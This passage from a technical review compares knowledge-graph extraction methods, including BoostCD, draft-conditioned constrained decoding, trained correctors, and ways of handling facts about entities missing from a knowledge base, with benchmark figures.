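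The Wikipedia test has a further problem for anyone who wants to reuse it. Šakota and West accept that pooling candidate facts from five models, including both versions of BoostIE, makes recall unreliable. The pooling also puts any new system at a disadvantage, because a correct fact that none of the five had proposed would count as wrong. Six students who did not know the project judged the candidates, and one of the paper's authors settled their disagreements, though an outsider would have been a safer choice.

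Unlike these limits, the loss of unlisted facts follows from the training target itself.

### Constraining a second pass with a free draft

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) describe Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding, a method that combines free and constrained generation and needs no training. A model first drafts an answer without the constraint. The same model or a smaller one is then given the question and the draft, and generates the final answer under the constraint.

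The method aims to reduce how much the constraint distorts the model's choices. At each step, Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, and the constraint's total cost for an output is

cost = log(1/Z₁) + log(1/Z₂) + … + log(1/Z_N)

The constraint doesn't change the model's output distribution if the model would have written only allowed tokens anyway. When a model would probably begin with "The answer is" but must begin with a JSON bracket, the probability it gives to allowed tokens, Z, is small, and the constraint changes the distribution a lot. A draft that already contains the answer makes the model more likely to go straight to the required format, so Z rises.

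Across six models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, the average share of answers that were both correct and valid rose from 32.9% with ordinary constrained decoding to 43.5%. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-14B produced:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Free draft, any format | 76.0% |
| Ordinary constrained decoding | 47.6% |
| Draft, then constrained pass | 58.6% |

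Nguyen and colleagues prove that a constraint does no harm when it allows the right answer, but their proof requires the reasoning to be the same with and without the constraint. The large loss in the second row does not contradict this proof, because the model had to write its reasoning inside the constrained JSON.

In another test, a small reasoning model got 63.2% of MATH500 right without a constraint, but only 51.2% when it reasoned freely and the constraint applied to the answer alone. Passing its draft to a separate model for the constrained step gave 62.6%. Constraining only the answer can therefore lower accuracy, and a team should compare it with a separate second pass. The extra time can be small. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method took 13% longer than ordinary constrained decoding.

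The second pass mostly copies the draft. In four models, it preserved 73% to 84% of correct drafts and corrected only 0.2% to 3.3% of wrong ones. BoostCD's second model learns from examples of the base model's errors, so it has a better chance of correcting them.

Reddy and colleagues did not test a list of names, where the draft could do harm. If the draft says that Carol Dollard works for PepsiCo, the second pass will be even more likely to write "Carol", and the constraint will then block "Dollard" as before. The draft raises Z when the constraint permits its content in some form, but is likely to lower Z when the right name is unlisted. Unlike BoostCD's boosted model, the second pass also has no constrained output to compare with the draft, so its input doesn't show which names are listed.

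One variant might avoid the substitution by writing several drafts, running the constrained pass on each, and keeping the output with the lowest total penalty. In the invented example with Carol Dollard, the allowed surnames had a combined probability of 0.003, which adds about 5.8 to the penalty. A draft that mentioned only PepsiCo's product would avoid that addition and probably be kept. The result would again be an omission, but the software could at least use a sudden fall in Z as a signal to save the draft for a person to read.

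### Correctors trained on better and worse outputs

Training a second model to repair the first one's output predates BoostCD. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a corrector without needing a reference answer for every input. They collected many outputs for the same input, scored them, and paired worse outputs with better ones so that the corrector could learn to turn one into the other. Training favoured pairs with a large improvement in score and a small change in text, so the corrector learned targeted edits.

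A 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 60.0% of a set of simple arithmetic problems, and the corrector raised this to 98.3%. On harder school mathematics, accuracy rose from 8.6% to 21.3%, or to 24.2% when the researchers applied the corrector only to wrong answers. The 2.9-point gap means that the corrector spoiled about a third of the answers that were already right. A team using BoostCD should check for the same damage by counting the correct listed triplets that appear in the base model's constrained output but not in the final output.

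Welleck and colleagues also tested sentences that had to contain certain words. Their learned corrector does not guarantee on its own that every required word appears, but it raised the share that did from 91.4% to 94.6%. Adding a constrained search raised it to 97.8%.

This approach is relevant to unlisted facts because of its scoring. BoostCD's target excludes such facts, but a score could reward a true unlisted fact with a suitable label and penalise an invented one. A person or an automated system would still have to tell true facts from invented ones during training.

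### What it would take to keep Carol Dollard

BoostCD's training targets could instead keep the true facts that each deletion affects and label them NIL. This would take little extra work, because the data's builders know exactly which facts those are.

The constraint in the final step would also need to allow a name after that label. If any text could follow the label, the model could invent names there. A second prefix tree, built from the phrases in the passage, would prevent most of this. It would permit "Carol Dollard" and block "Gladwell Encyclopedic Dictionary", which does not appear in the passage. It would also block correct names that appear only in part in the passage.

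Deciding which unlisted facts to believe is harder. For the PepsiCo passage, the unconstrained output contains both Carol Dollard's true employer and the false claim that she appears in that dictionary. The constrained output contains neither triplet. Because both triplets concern the same unlisted person, the two outputs differ in the same way on the true fact and the invented one. Comparing the outputs can suggest that a name is unlisted, but evidence for the fact must come from another source.

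Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Linking Surface Facts to Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* that recognising unlisted entities and relations is harder than linking listed ones correctly. *Bridging Modalities and Transferring Knowledge* (2025) still calls this an open problem and notes that a triplet with no match in the knowledge base may be new or incorrect.

The simplest source of evidence is a human reviewer. Software can queue every unconstrained triplet with an unlisted name for review, and the synthetic test gives a rough idea of what the queue would contain. For every 100 facts in the altered texts, unconstrained SynthIE wrote 23 true triplets about deleted entities and 41 wrong triplets. The queue would hold all 23 and an unknown share of the 41, so at least 36% of it would be true. In the worst case, review is worthwhile if recovering a fact justifies about 2.8 checks.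 On real text, where the model invents more, the share of true triplets could be lower.

Another model can do some of this checking by judging whether the passage supports the triplet. The passage says that Carol Dollard once worked for PepsiCo, so the triplet about her employer should pass and the one about the dictionary should fail. This check establishes only that the passage makes the claim, not that the claim is true.

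Requiring support from a separate collection of documents is much stricter. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* tested such a rule on links that researchers had deleted from a knowledge graph. When a link is missing, its system searches for passages about the entity and the relation, takes a candidate answer from those passages, and scores the evidence for the resulting fact:

score = 0.65 × support + 0.35 × agreement

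Support is 1 if a language model finds that the passages state the fact, 0.6 if it is uncertain and 0 if it finds that they do not. Agreement rises from 0 to 1 with the number of separate articles that mention both entities. The system adds a fact if it scores at least 0.5 and does not conflict with a stored one. Clear support is therefore enough to reach the threshold without any agreement, while a fact with no support cannot reach it however many articles mention both entities.

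Between 15% and 21% of the facts the system added matched deleted ones, compared with 3% to 14% for an earlier system that filled gaps from the language model's memory. But 24% to 50% of the facts it rejected were correct. Among proposed facts that were correct, 76% to 96% had no supporting passage in the collection, because few passages directly stated the link between the two entities. An extraction system always has the passage a fact came from, so it can avoid most of this loss by checking that passage and requiring a second source only when an error would be serious.

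### Systems that add new entries

Several systems from 2025 already create entries for entities that the knowledge base lacks. None of them uses BoostCD's pair of outputs.

*ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam et al., 2025) describes the system Apple uses to update its knowledge graph. The system looks for missing or outdated facts, mainly on recently edited Wikipedia pages. A language model extracts candidate facts, using a prompt that lists the relations suited to the entity's type. A second language model checks each candidate against the page, and another component ranks those that pass. If a name matches no existing entity, the system creates a new entity.

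The check against the page removed 35% of the invented facts. Ranking the candidates helped raise precision from 91% for the raw extractions to 98.8%. Staff audit about 2,000 random facts a week, and the system stays in use only if its precision is at least 95%. It has added 19 million facts, so even 98.8% precision would leave about 230,000 errors. Khorshidi and colleagues do not give a separate figure for newly created entities, which are likely harder than new facts about known ones.

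A new entity may also appear under several names, and could receive a separate entry for each one if the mentions aren't grouped. *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data* (2025) describes a system for criminal investigations, where most of the people in the messages have no Wikipedia entry. A small classifier estimates whether the best existing match is correct, and labels the mention NIL if it judges the match wrong. The system then groups the NIL mentions that seem to refer to the same person. In one example, "steve brown" and "steve" become one new entity and "Tom" becomes another. The graph records where each entity appears, so an investigator can return to the original message.

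*EMERGE* (Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that counts such additions as correct answers. The test pairs 233,000 Wikipedia passages with the changes each passage implies for an earlier copy of Wikidata. Some of these changes require adding a new entity and a fact about it, which GenIE and the version of ReLiK that links its output to a knowledge base cannot do.

GPT-5.1 with five worked examples recovered 35.6% of these facts, the best result for a system that received no hints about the right entries. It wrote names as ordinary text, so it never had to decide whether an entity was new. Another version of GPT-5.1 recovered 30.6% when given 32 possibly relevant Wikidata items and 43.2% when given the correct existing entities and relations. In both cases, the prompt also revealed that the passage required a new entity, which a system in ordinary use would have to work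 out.

Zaporojets and colleagues report only measures of recall. They reason that a fact missing from their reference may still be true, so precision would be unreliable. Their test measures how many new facts a system recovers, but a team would need to check a sample of the output by hand to estimate how many it invents.
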